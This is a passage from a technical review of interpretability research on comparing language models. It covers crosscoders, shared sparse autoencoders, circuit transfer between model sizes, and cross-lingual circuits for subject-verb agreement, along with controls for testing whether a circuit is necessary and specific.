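$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x}^A = W_d^A f + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B f + b^B$$

Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping most features at zero. Each feature has one value for each input but a separate direction in each model. Researchers usually classify a feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions. Similar lengths suggest that the models share the feature, and a length near zero in one model suggests that only the other model has it.

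The models don't need the same tokenizer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B by extending a window in each model until both windows covered the same text. If one model splits *conozco* into three tokens and the other into two, the comparison can start once both windows cover the whole word.

### When training makes features look shared

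A crosscoder feature has only one value, so it is active in both models at once. If Llama represents a concept and Qwen doesn't, Llama's activations alone can activate the feature. Qwen's direction for it should then have zero length, but training favours features that reduce both models' errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the length almost never reaches zero. In artificial data with known concepts, their crosscoders also learned shared concepts before those that belonged to only one model.

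Their remedy reserves some features for each model and keeps them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. This recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also notes that many reserved features correspond to shared concepts.

The sparsity penalty can cause the opposite error, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The penalty shortens a feature's directions, just as it shrinks feature values in an ordinary SAE. Suppose a feature's direction should have length 1 in a chat model and 0.2 in the base model from which the chat model was trained. A penalty that reduces the first length to 0.75 reduces the second to zero, so the feature looks exclusive to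 the chat model although both models have it. A shared concept can also look exclusive if the crosscoder reconstructs it from other features in the base model. Both errors were common in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. A version that kept a fixed number of the strongest features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided them.

A control can show how much of the apparent sharing comes from training the crosscoder. *ChronoLens* (2026), which studies language change, trains a "null" crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and procedure as its main one. For two language models, a suitable null could pair one model's activations on each text with the other model's activations on a random text, so any features that still looked shared would be artefacts.

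### Letting each model choose its features alone

Another safeguard is to give each model its own encoder and test whether the encoders agree. In a universal SAE, as Ognev and colleagues describe it, the encoder of one randomly chosen model encodes each batch, and every model's decoder must reconstruct that model's activations from the result. Their SharedSAE extends this to four language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, with 32,768 features and 128 active at a time. In half of the training steps, the four encoders jointly determine which features are active, and in the other half one encoder determines them for all four models.

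The joint choice is sensitive to scale, like Wilam's threshold. Typical activation sizes differ by up to a factor of about 1,000 across the four models. Without correction, Gemma had 93% of the vote, so Ognev and colleagues normalise each model's votes.

When the models chose features jointly, feature values correlated more strongly across models with SPARC, an earlier method, than with SharedSAE. When each model chose alone, the correlation was stronger with SharedSAE. The joint choice itself accounts for part of the first result, so only the second is a real test of agreement. When choosing alone, the four models shared an average of 59 of their 128 features at each token. For a typical feature, about 31 of the 50 tokens that activated it most were the same in all four models, compared with about 13 for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards.

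Training still contributes to this agreement. In a smaller experiment, removing the training term that makes one model's features reconstruct another's activations cut the overlap in top tokens from 20 to 10. However, each encoder reads only its own model's activations, so training can't create a distinction that those activations lack. A plural feature can respond to plurals in Gemma only if Gemma's activations distinguish them from singulars.

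It's less clear that the models use the features in the same way. Scores for each feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models, which Ognev and colleagues call partial alignment. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also trains a single SAE for several models, after mapping their activations into a common space. Across 590 candidate features, the sets of inputs that most activated the same feature in different models had a median Jaccard index of 0.569. This index also measures what the features respond to, not how they affect the output.

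### Crosscoders and subject–verb agreement

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, have applied crosscoders to grammar, but between checkpoints of one training run instead of between separately trained models. They used 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, and estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the preference for the correct verb. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the effect:

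$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{effect}_c|}{\sum_k |\text{effect}_k|}$$

One Pythia feature detects plural nouns for people, such as "students". Its shares were 0.02 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. Early features often responded to particular word pieces, while later ones more often responded to grammatical classes. Some important features were specific to the 4-billion-token or 286-billion-token checkpoint, although accuracy was about the same at both. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that Pythia's circuit keeps changing after the model has learned the task.

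The same calculation could compare two models, with a few changes. It currently ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that promotes the right verb in one model and the wrong verb in the other would get equal shares and appear common to both. Pythia-1b has neurons that favour the wrong verb, so the comparison should include the sign.

Researchers would also have to choose which layers to pair. Bayazit and colleagues used the middle layer of each checkpoint. If Wilam is right that Python constructs are most distinct much later in Qwen than in DeepSeek, pairing layers at equal depth would compare different stages of processing.

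### From similar activations to working transfer

Activations that match well across two models may still have no effect when researchers use the match to intervene. In the small study *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small networks to translate one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated activations identified the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Inserting them while the second model was writing had a detectable effect in only one pair. In that pair, the output matched the intended question in 23% of 30 trials, and in none when an unrelated activation was inserted instead.

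*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 16 models solving reasoning problems. Their representations were most alike on the problems where reasoning failed, and much less alike while the models were generating answers. The paper suggests that findings about how models process input carry over between architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits don't. Subject-verb agreement involves both reading the subject and producing a verb, so these results don't show how well an agreement circuit would carry over.

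### Learning a map between circuits

Shao and colleagues try to predict a large model's circuit from a small model's. Their units are attention heads and MLP blocks, 528 in Llama-3 1B and 700 in the 3B model. Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA) works as follows:

1. An attribution method gives each unit in the small model a score for the task. The scores form a row of 528 numbers, $s$.
2. Multiplying $s$ by a matrix $W$, which has 528 × 700 entries, gives a predicted score for each unit in the large model.
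3. An S-shaped function turns each predicted score into a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. The large model runs on a corrupted prompt, with each unit's activation replaced by a mixture of its clean and corrupted values:

$$\tilde{a}_j = m_j\,a_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j)\,a_j^{\text{corrupted}}$$

5. Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{mixed}}) + \lambda \cdot \text{average}(m)$$

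The first term, KL divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from its predictions on the clean prompt. The second term keeps the masks small, because setting every mask to 1 would minimize the first term by restoring the clean run perfectly. If a unit's predicted score is 2, its mask is about 0.88. If its activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the unit gets a value of 8.8.

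To test a circuit, Shao and colleagues rank the large model's units by predicted score and calculate the area under the faithfulness curve (CPR). In the most demanding setting, they train $W$ on five tasks and test it on a sixth. The "gold" circuit comes from running the attribution method directly on the large model. The results for Llama-3 1B to 3B were:

| Task | Random $W$ | Scrambled source scores | Transferred | Gold |
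|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Matching layers by relative depth, without training, also scored 0.25 on every task. The transferred circuits beat all these controls, so the small model's scores help. But the scrambled scores are an unnatural input for $W$. Giving $W$ the real scores for a different task would show whether it has learned a correspondence or just produces a mask that works for most tasks.

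Testing $W$ on an unseen task is essential. When Shao and colleagues train and test it on the same task, $W$ can produce any mask from almost any fixed list of source scores, so it can succeed even if the two circuits don't correspond.

### Why a transferred circuit can beat the gold one

On addition and subtraction, the gold circuits did no better than the random baseline. A ranking scores 0.25 if its top half restores nothing and the full model restores everything, because the area under the curve between those two points is ½ × 0.5 × 1. So beating the gold circuit on these tasks only means beating a ranking that failed.

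Direct attribution averaged 0.31 on the 1B model, 0.38 on the 3B model and 0.73 on the 8B model. These results don't support Shao and colleagues' suggestion that attribution works better on small models, which would give DFA cleaner scores to start from. A more likely reason for DFA's performance is that it trains on interventions in the large model, which are close to what the test measures. Attribution estimates each unit's effect separately and may miss units that matter only together. When Shao and colleagues trained $W$ to reproduce the gold scores, it averaged only 0.31 on unseen tasks.

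The gold circuit is therefore another estimate, not the upper bound that Shao and colleagues call it. A stronger reference would be a mask trained directly on the large model for the same task, or a circuit of connections, which scored much better than circuits of whole units in MIB.

Where direct attribution works well, the transferred circuits fall far behind. These are the multiple-choice results, with the best of DFA's training settings for each pair. The last column subtracts the random baseline from both scores before dividing:

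| Source and target | Transferred | Gold | Share of gold | Share above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

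Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap between models grows. In the Llama rows, however, the transferred score hardly changes, and its share of the gold score falls because the gold score doubles. In Qwen, the transfer itself is poor. Transfer also failed for indirect objects from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, where the gold circuit scored 1.42 and the transferred one at most 0.25.

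### The same algorithm in different components

A map that pairs components can fail even if two models solve a task in the same way. According to Shao and colleagues, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) found that similar algorithms recur across checkpoints and model sizes although the components vary. In Pythia-1b's agreement circuit, for example, a layer-13 head took over the job that a layer-15 head did earlier in training, so a useful correspondence between checkpoints would pair the early layer-15 head with the later layer-13 head, not with itself.

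DFA could in principle learn such a pairing, but Shao and colleagues didn't test it on grammar. Agreement suits the method because "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" already form a clean and corrupted pair. A list like BLiMP could supply dozens of training tasks, whereas Shao and colleagues had six. Testing would require holding out whole categories, because near-duplicate paradigms would otherwise make transfer look easy. Some paradigms would need new prompts, since BLiMP contrasts a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, while DFA needs two prompts that call for different continuations.

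Choosing which units to match is a harder problem. Much of Pythia-1b's agreement circuit consists of individual hidden neurons, which a map between whole MLP blocks can't distinguish. A full matrix from the hidden neurons of Pythia-410m to those of Pythia-1b would have 98,304 × 131,072 entries, or about 13 billion, many times the number of parameters in the two models. Keeping only the 500 highest-scoring neurons in each model would reduce this to 250,000 entries, but finding those neurons in the larger model would require the same attribution step that the transfer was supposed to avoid.

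## Comparing circuits for the same grammar in different human languages

A multilingual model avoids the matching problem because it processes every language with the same weights. Head 7 in layer 13 is the same head whether the input is English or Spanish, so researchers can extract an agreement circuit for each language and compare the two unit by unit. Wilam's comparison of Python and Rust also relied on shared weights. Researchers can then check whether a pattern found in one model, such as Spanish having more in common with Italian than with Swedish, also appears in other models.

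As with Python and Rust, any overlap between languages needs a baseline, because some heads matter for almost any text.

### One number signal for English and Spanish

Early work looked at single neurons. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) identified the 30 neurons that most influenced agreement in each language. These overlapped more across languages in models that predict the next word than in models that fill in blanks. The paper also warned that agreement probably depends on sets of neurons, which a search for single neurons can misrepresent.

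*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traced more of the circuit in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. Its prompts were English phrases like "The executive that embarrassed the manager", Spanish ones like "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer that helped the singer"), and a plural version of each. In both languages, activation patching singled out head 7 in layer 13, while one head in layer 17 helped with the correct verb and another worked against it.

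The output of the layer-13 head varies mainly along one direction, which separates singular subjects from plural ones. Hidden neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP block responds to this signal, promoting "are" and "were" when its value is positive and "is" and "has" when it is negative. Pythia-1b's agreement circuit also carries grammatical number in a single direction of one head's output. Both heads are number 7 in layer 13, but this is a coincidence because the order of heads is arbitrary.

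Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the number direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences. Adding it made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. Most of the other likely next words stayed the same. In one example, *eran* and *son* ("were" and "are") replaced *era* and *es* ("was" and "is") in the top ten predictions. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than an overlap between two lists of heads, because the English direction also works in Spanish.

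The head may still get its information from different words in the two languages. The English phrase "The executives that embarrassed the manager" marks the plural only on the noun, while the Spanish "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante" also marks it on the article and the verb in the relative clause.

Part of the circuit also depends on the language. The MLP block in layer 17 contributes more in Spanish than in English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a neuron in that block that is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese.

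They found heads with a similar role in two other models: head 6 of layer 22 in Gemma 7B and head 3 of layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but reversed it only after plural subjects. All three models come from the same developer, so this doesn't show that other model families also use a single head.

### An ending that Chinese doesn't need

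In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese on one task that works the same way in both languages and one that doesn't. The first was indirect object identification, in which the model has to supply whichever of two names isn't repeated. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, they counted how often each attention head made a large contribution.

The counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72. For comparison, the correlation between this task and an unrelated one, both in English, was 0.48. Heads that matter for many tasks could therefore account for much of the similarity between the languages, but probably not all of it.

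The other task used prompts like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs "walked" and Chinese repeats the same form of the verb. In Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, three heads in layer 21 promoted the right verb in both languages. Two heads in layer 19 promoted past-tense forms and mattered mainly in English.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the MLP blocks in the last few layers. The model's accuracy at preferring the English past tense to the present fell from 97.4% to 47.4%, close to chance. The share of prompts for which the correct verb was the model's top answer fell from 58.1% to 17.7% in English but hardly changed in Chinese (25.1% to 24.2%).

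This suggests that the languages share the step that retrieves the verb and that English adds a step for the ending. But the Chinese result is weaker than it looks because the model rarely gave the right answer even before the ablation. Repeating a verb is also a simpler task than changing its form.

Zhang and colleagues also tested indirect object identification in two models that were each trained on one language, GPT-2 small for English and CPM-distilled for Chinese. Both models had heads that detect the repeated name, heads that reduce attention to it and heads that copy the other name, though mostly in different positions. Each model also had one type of head that the other lacked. Models can therefore develop similar circuits for two languages without learning them together.

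### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. In the cases they tested, the verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between because only the third person singular has a different ending.

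The prompts were translations of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". The researchers switched the pronoun between "I" and "you", "I" and "he", "he" and "they", or "we" and "they". They then patched one attention head at a time, using 50 prompts for each switch in each direction, and measured the effect in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the average increase in the logit of the correct token $y$ for the clean prompt:

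$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L^{\text{patched}}_i[y_i] - L^{\text{corrupted}}_i[y_i]\right)$$

Minimal-pair recovery is the usual patching ratio, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), applied to the difference between the logits of the two endings. In this invented example, the clean prompt calls for Spanish *meto* ("I put") and the corrupted one for *metes* ("you put"):

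| Run | Logit of "-o" | Logit of "-es" | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | | |
| Corrupted | 8 | 12 | | |
| Head A patched | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Head B patched | 10 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

Head A affects the choice of ending, while head B makes both endings more likely. Only minimal-pair recovery distinguishes the two heads, but it requires two different endings. Swedish uses *talar* ("speak") with every pronoun, so comparisons that include Swedish have to use target-logit recovery.

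Each language has a map with one score per head, or 1,024 in Llama-2-7B. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores and calculated the Pearson correlation between the maps for two languages, always within the same model and for the same switch of pronoun. Because this ignores signs, a head that promotes the right ending in Finnish and suppresses it in Greek makes the two languages look more alike.

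### Which languages resemble one another

Among the 24 languages with verb agreement, the average correlation under minimal-pair recovery was 0.588. A correlation of that size means one language's map accounts for about 35% of the variation in another's. The correlations varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The average was highest when patching restored "you" in place of "I" (0.69) and lowest when it restored "we" in place of "they" (0.50). These replacements may run in the opposite direction, depending on which pronoun counts as the starting point.

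Pearson correlation gives the most weight to heads with extreme scores. Rank correlation, which doesn't, was noisier and separated strong from weak overlap less clearly. The evidence for sharing therefore comes mainly from a small number of important heads.

Under target-logit recovery, the circuits for two languages with agreement were more alike than those for a language with agreement and one without, in every model family. The English circuits also became more similar to those for languages with agreement when the switch involved the third person singular, as in "I speak" and "he speaks". This increase appeared in all six models and was largest in Gemma and BLOOM.

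The choice of pronouns doesn't seem to explain the English result. The minimal-pair correlations for the 24 languages average 0.59 both for the switches that change the English verb and for those that don't.

But noise might explain part of it. When the verb form stays the same, changing the pronoun should affect the verb's logit less, so the head scores will be smaller and random variation will make up more of the map. Correlating the results from two halves of the prompts would show how much noise lowers the figures, as with Wilam's rankings.

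The similarity between circuits in different languages didn't depend consistently on a model's size or its accuracy in each language. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made little difference. In BLOOM-1b7, similarity tended to rise between steps 1,000 and 300,000 of training, so the overlap seems to develop gradually.

### Attention to the pronoun

Gidi and colleagues also measured where the 20 highest-scoring heads directed their attention just before the model predicted the ending:

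| Heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with agreement, minimal-pair | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Languages with agreement, target-logit | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Languages without agreement, target-logit | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

The extra attention to the pronoun makes sense because the ending depends on it. When a head was in the top 20 for two languages with agreement, the way it split its attention in the two languages had an average similarity of about 0.93.

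The 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only three numbers per head and the rest of the prompt usually gets most of the attention. Even the averages in the last two rows of the table, which Gidi and colleagues treat as clearly different, score 0.97 or more on both cosine similarity and correlation. Comparing heads that have nothing to do with agreement would give a baseline for the 0.93.

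### Conjugation tables are not sentences

The prompts look like the start of a conjugation table in a textbook. A model might complete them with the help of memorised tables, using heads that it doesn't use for "The keys to the cabinet". The prompts also have no distractor, because the pronoun comes just before the verb.

The model can also make its prediction at different positions. *Meto* is two tokens, so the model predicts the ending at "met", and an attention head has to bring information there from the pronoun. *Como* ("I eat") is a single token, so the model predicts it at the pronoun, where that information is already present. Languages with different proportions of these two cases could have different maps for this reason alone. The filters on tokens and accuracy can also leave different kinds of verbs in each language, which makes differences between the maps harder to interpret.

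Leaving out the MLP blocks could make the languages look more alike than they are, because some of the clearest differences between languages in the studies of Spanish and Chinese were in late MLP blocks. That may not hold for every task. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) found that, for multi-step factual questions, patching MLP blocks had nearly the same effect for every pair of languages, while the effects of patching attention varied more.

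### A direction learned in one language and tested in another

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used ordinary sentence structures, such as "The man near the cabinet is". They covered 15 languages, though not all of them in every test, and four models. For each language they trained a direction $a$, with length 1, that controls the verb's number. If $b$ is the model's internal vector for a singular sentence and $s$ the vector for its plural version, the intervention produces

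$$b' = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

This changes $b$ only along $a$. For example, if $b$ is (1, 4), $s$ is (3, 7) and $a$ is (1, 0), the result is (3, 4). The researchers then used the direction from one language on sentences in another.

Directions for number agreement transferred between languages better than they did in the control tests. One control replaced the verbs with unrelated words, so that "The man" had to be followed by "dog" and "The men" by "run". Another applied the directions to different constructions. Directions for pronoun gender and for questions with a missing object also transferred between languages.

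Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar, but language family alone didn't explain the differences. Similar languages also tend to share vocabulary and tokens, and Boguraev and colleagues didn't have enough data to separate their effects from that of grammar. Transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, which suggests that shared tokens don't fully explain it. In mGPT, one of the models, the amount of training text in a language was only weakly related to how well number directions transferred to or from it.

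If a direction transfers between two languages, the model represents some of the same information in the same way in both, but the rest of the mechanism may differ. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual as well as a singular and a plural. A direction from English might work less well in Arabic, but that wouldn't show how the model handles the dual.

### The same heads with different signals

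A head can matter in two languages but respond to different information in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that identifies what causes a head to attend to a particular token. They tested it on indirect objects, so the results are only indirectly relevant to agreement.

An attention head calculates a score for each pair of tokens. Ignoring adjustments for position and bias, the score is

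$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

where $x_d$ is the vector at the token that receives information, $x_s$ is the vector at the token that supplies it, and $\Omega$ comes from the head's weights. The right-hand side uses a standard decomposition of $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each pair acts as a separate channel. ACC++ works backwards from the answer:

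1. It starts with the components that directly promote the right name, such as a head that attends to that name from the last word.
2. It splits the vectors at those tokens into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output along the head's directions. Each piece is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention, then removes the largest contributors until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals.
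4. It repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced these signals.

The method doesn't need a corrupted prompt and gives a separate circuit for every prompt. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal.

Suppose a head has two channels with strengths 3 and 2. In an English prompt, the two tokens have values of 2 and 1 on the first channel and zero on the second, for a score of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. In a Spanish prompt, they have values of 1.5 and 2 on the second channel and zero on the first, for a score of 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. If the other scores are also the same, the head attends equally strongly to the right name in both languages but uses a different channel in each, which a map of important heads wouldn't show.

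Franco and colleagues traced 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT and Gemma-2 2B. Most of the heads and MLP blocks in the circuits appeared in all four languages. The researchers compared the circuits by the connections and channels each one used, with one minus the Jaccard index as the distance. The circuits in mGPT clustered by the order of the two names and then, within each cluster, by language, while those in Gemma clustered only by language.

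The distance between two languages' circuits also rose with the distance between the languages themselves:

| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Genetic distance here means how distantly the languages are related by descent. These correlations come from only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Three of the four languages are Romance, so a difference between English and the other three could produce most of the correlation. Adding German and Dutch would make the test better.

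The method could also somewhat exaggerate the separation between languages. If a signal lies between two of a head's directions, the method may assign it to one channel in Spanish and the other in French, even though the signal is nearly the same in both languages.

Signals can also differ within one language. In GPT-2, a head that copies the correct name receives very different signals depending on which name comes first. Sentence structure can therefore matter as much as language, or more, as it did in mGPT. Gidi and colleagues used nearly the same template in every language, which removes this source of variation, so their maps might be less alike for ordinary sentences with different structures.

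The language-specific signals that Franco and colleagues studied can coexist with a common number direction in English and Spanish. Those signals determine where a head attends, while the number direction is part of what a head writes. A head could find the subject using different cues in each language and then write the same plural signal.

### Shared heads, signals and features

Two languages share attention heads when the same heads affect the verb in both, and they share a signal when those heads use the same information. Researchers can test for a shared signal by moving a signal from one language to another. The evidence for shared heads covers more languages, but the evidence for a shared number signal is more informative about how the circuit works.

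For features, "shared" often means only that the same feature is active in several languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured this in models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used a transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers, and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

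$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is language $l$'s share of the feature's activity. A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in French and German only scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers. A model trained without English showed the same pattern. Among the circuits that Harrasse and colleagues examined, those for determiners (words like "the") remained largely language-specific.

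The layer therefore matters when researchers compare features. Brinkmann and colleagues found shared features for number, gender and tense in the middle layer of their models, where this pattern predicts the most sharing. Their results don't show how much the languages share in the layers that recognise particular words or choose a verb form.

Models may handle subject-verb agreement with language-specific components in early and late layers and shared ones in between. Early layers would recognise a plural subject from the words of each language, a shared signal would carry the subject's number, and late neurons would promote the right verb forms. The studies of English and Spanish support the last two steps in Gemma, but none of this work traces all three steps across many languages.

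## Testing whether a circuit drives its own concept and no other

The attention heads that recur across languages might be specific to agreement, or a model might need them for almost any text. In either case, the maps for Spanish and Italian would look alike. To find out which is true, researchers have to remove the heads and check whether the model gets worse at anything besides agreement.

Li and Subramani treat this as one of four properties that a circuit should have. Each property has a test, and each test can give a good result for the wrong reason:

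| Property | Test | What could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the circuit and measure the loss | Removing any set of that size does damage |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the circuit and measure what remains | A large enough random set also works |
| Consistency | Extract a circuit for each example and see which units recur | Large sets overlap by chance |
| Specificity | Remove the circuit and measure the loss on other tasks | Some tasks suffer more from any damage |

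All four tests therefore need a control, which is a random set of units that matches the circuit in size and type.

### Choosing the control

For necessity, Li and Subramani build the control into the definition:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{control removed}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

The control set has as many attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn at random from the rest of the model. If a model scores 90% when intact, 75% without the control set and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

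The type of unit matters because removing some types does more damage than removing others. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing random units from attention and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while removing random coordinates of the residual stream damaged performance generally. A set of residual-stream coordinates would therefore look important compared with random MLP units even if it had nothing to do with grammar.

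Layers can differ in the same way, so *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) takes equal numbers of random neurons from each layer as its control. Disabling 5,228 "key" grammar neurons, about 1.1% of the total, changed the part of speech of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the control. This is good evidence that the key neurons are necessary, but not that they are specific to grammar, because they might also be needed for arithmetic.

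The effect of removing units also depends on the value that replaces them. In the test by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, removing random units did more damage when the replacement was an average than when it was zero. That average was almost exactly zero in five of the seven models, so most of the difference must come from the other two, Gemma and GPT-2.

A set that matches the circuit in size, type and layers can still be a poor control if its values are much smaller than the circuit's. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Methods that compare activations tend to select these neurons, and setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance on everything.

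A test of specificity needs a control that measures how fragile each task is. Suppose that removing an agreement circuit lowers the agreement score by 40 points and the addition score by 10. If removing a random set of components lowers them by 35 and 5, the circuit's removal does only 5 points of extra damage on each task, so the circuit isn't specific to agreement.

### Statistical tests from 2024

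Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made some of these ideas into formal tests. They examined two circuits that came from programs compiled into small transformers, and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits handled indirect objects, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt ("greater-than"), repeating an earlier sequence (induction), and filling in variable names in Python docstrings. Three strict tests compared each circuit with an ideal:

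- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better.
- Independence: without the circuit, the rest of the model should have scores that are unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections on a path added at random.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the other two passed none. Equivalence is very strict, since a circuit that did even slightly worse than the model on every example would fail. But a circuit passes equivalence or independence unless there is evidence of a violation, so testing fewer examples makes passing easier.

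Two looser tests compared the discovered circuits with 100 random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing random connections from outside it, but the docstring circuit failed this second test when the random connections could also include its own. Shi and colleagues could also delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without making it less faithful.

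They concluded that these circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. None of their tests measured the damage to other tasks.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani measured that damage on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions from the ARC test. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

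For 1,000 examples of each task, they scored every unit separately with EAP-IG and RelP, two fast ways to estimate the effect of patching a unit. They took the top 10% of units as each example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits as the task circuit. "Reuse" is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. They did this once with components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) as the units and once with MLP hidden neurons.

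They then set each task circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples of every task. The specificity gap is the loss on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average loss on that task from removing the other five circuits:

| Units and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
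| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific, while neuron circuits are the reverse. Replacing values with averages instead of zeros did not change this pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

Component counts explain much of the first result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, and each example's circuit contains about 24 of them. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so the circuits for addition and for science questions could hardly differ. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical.

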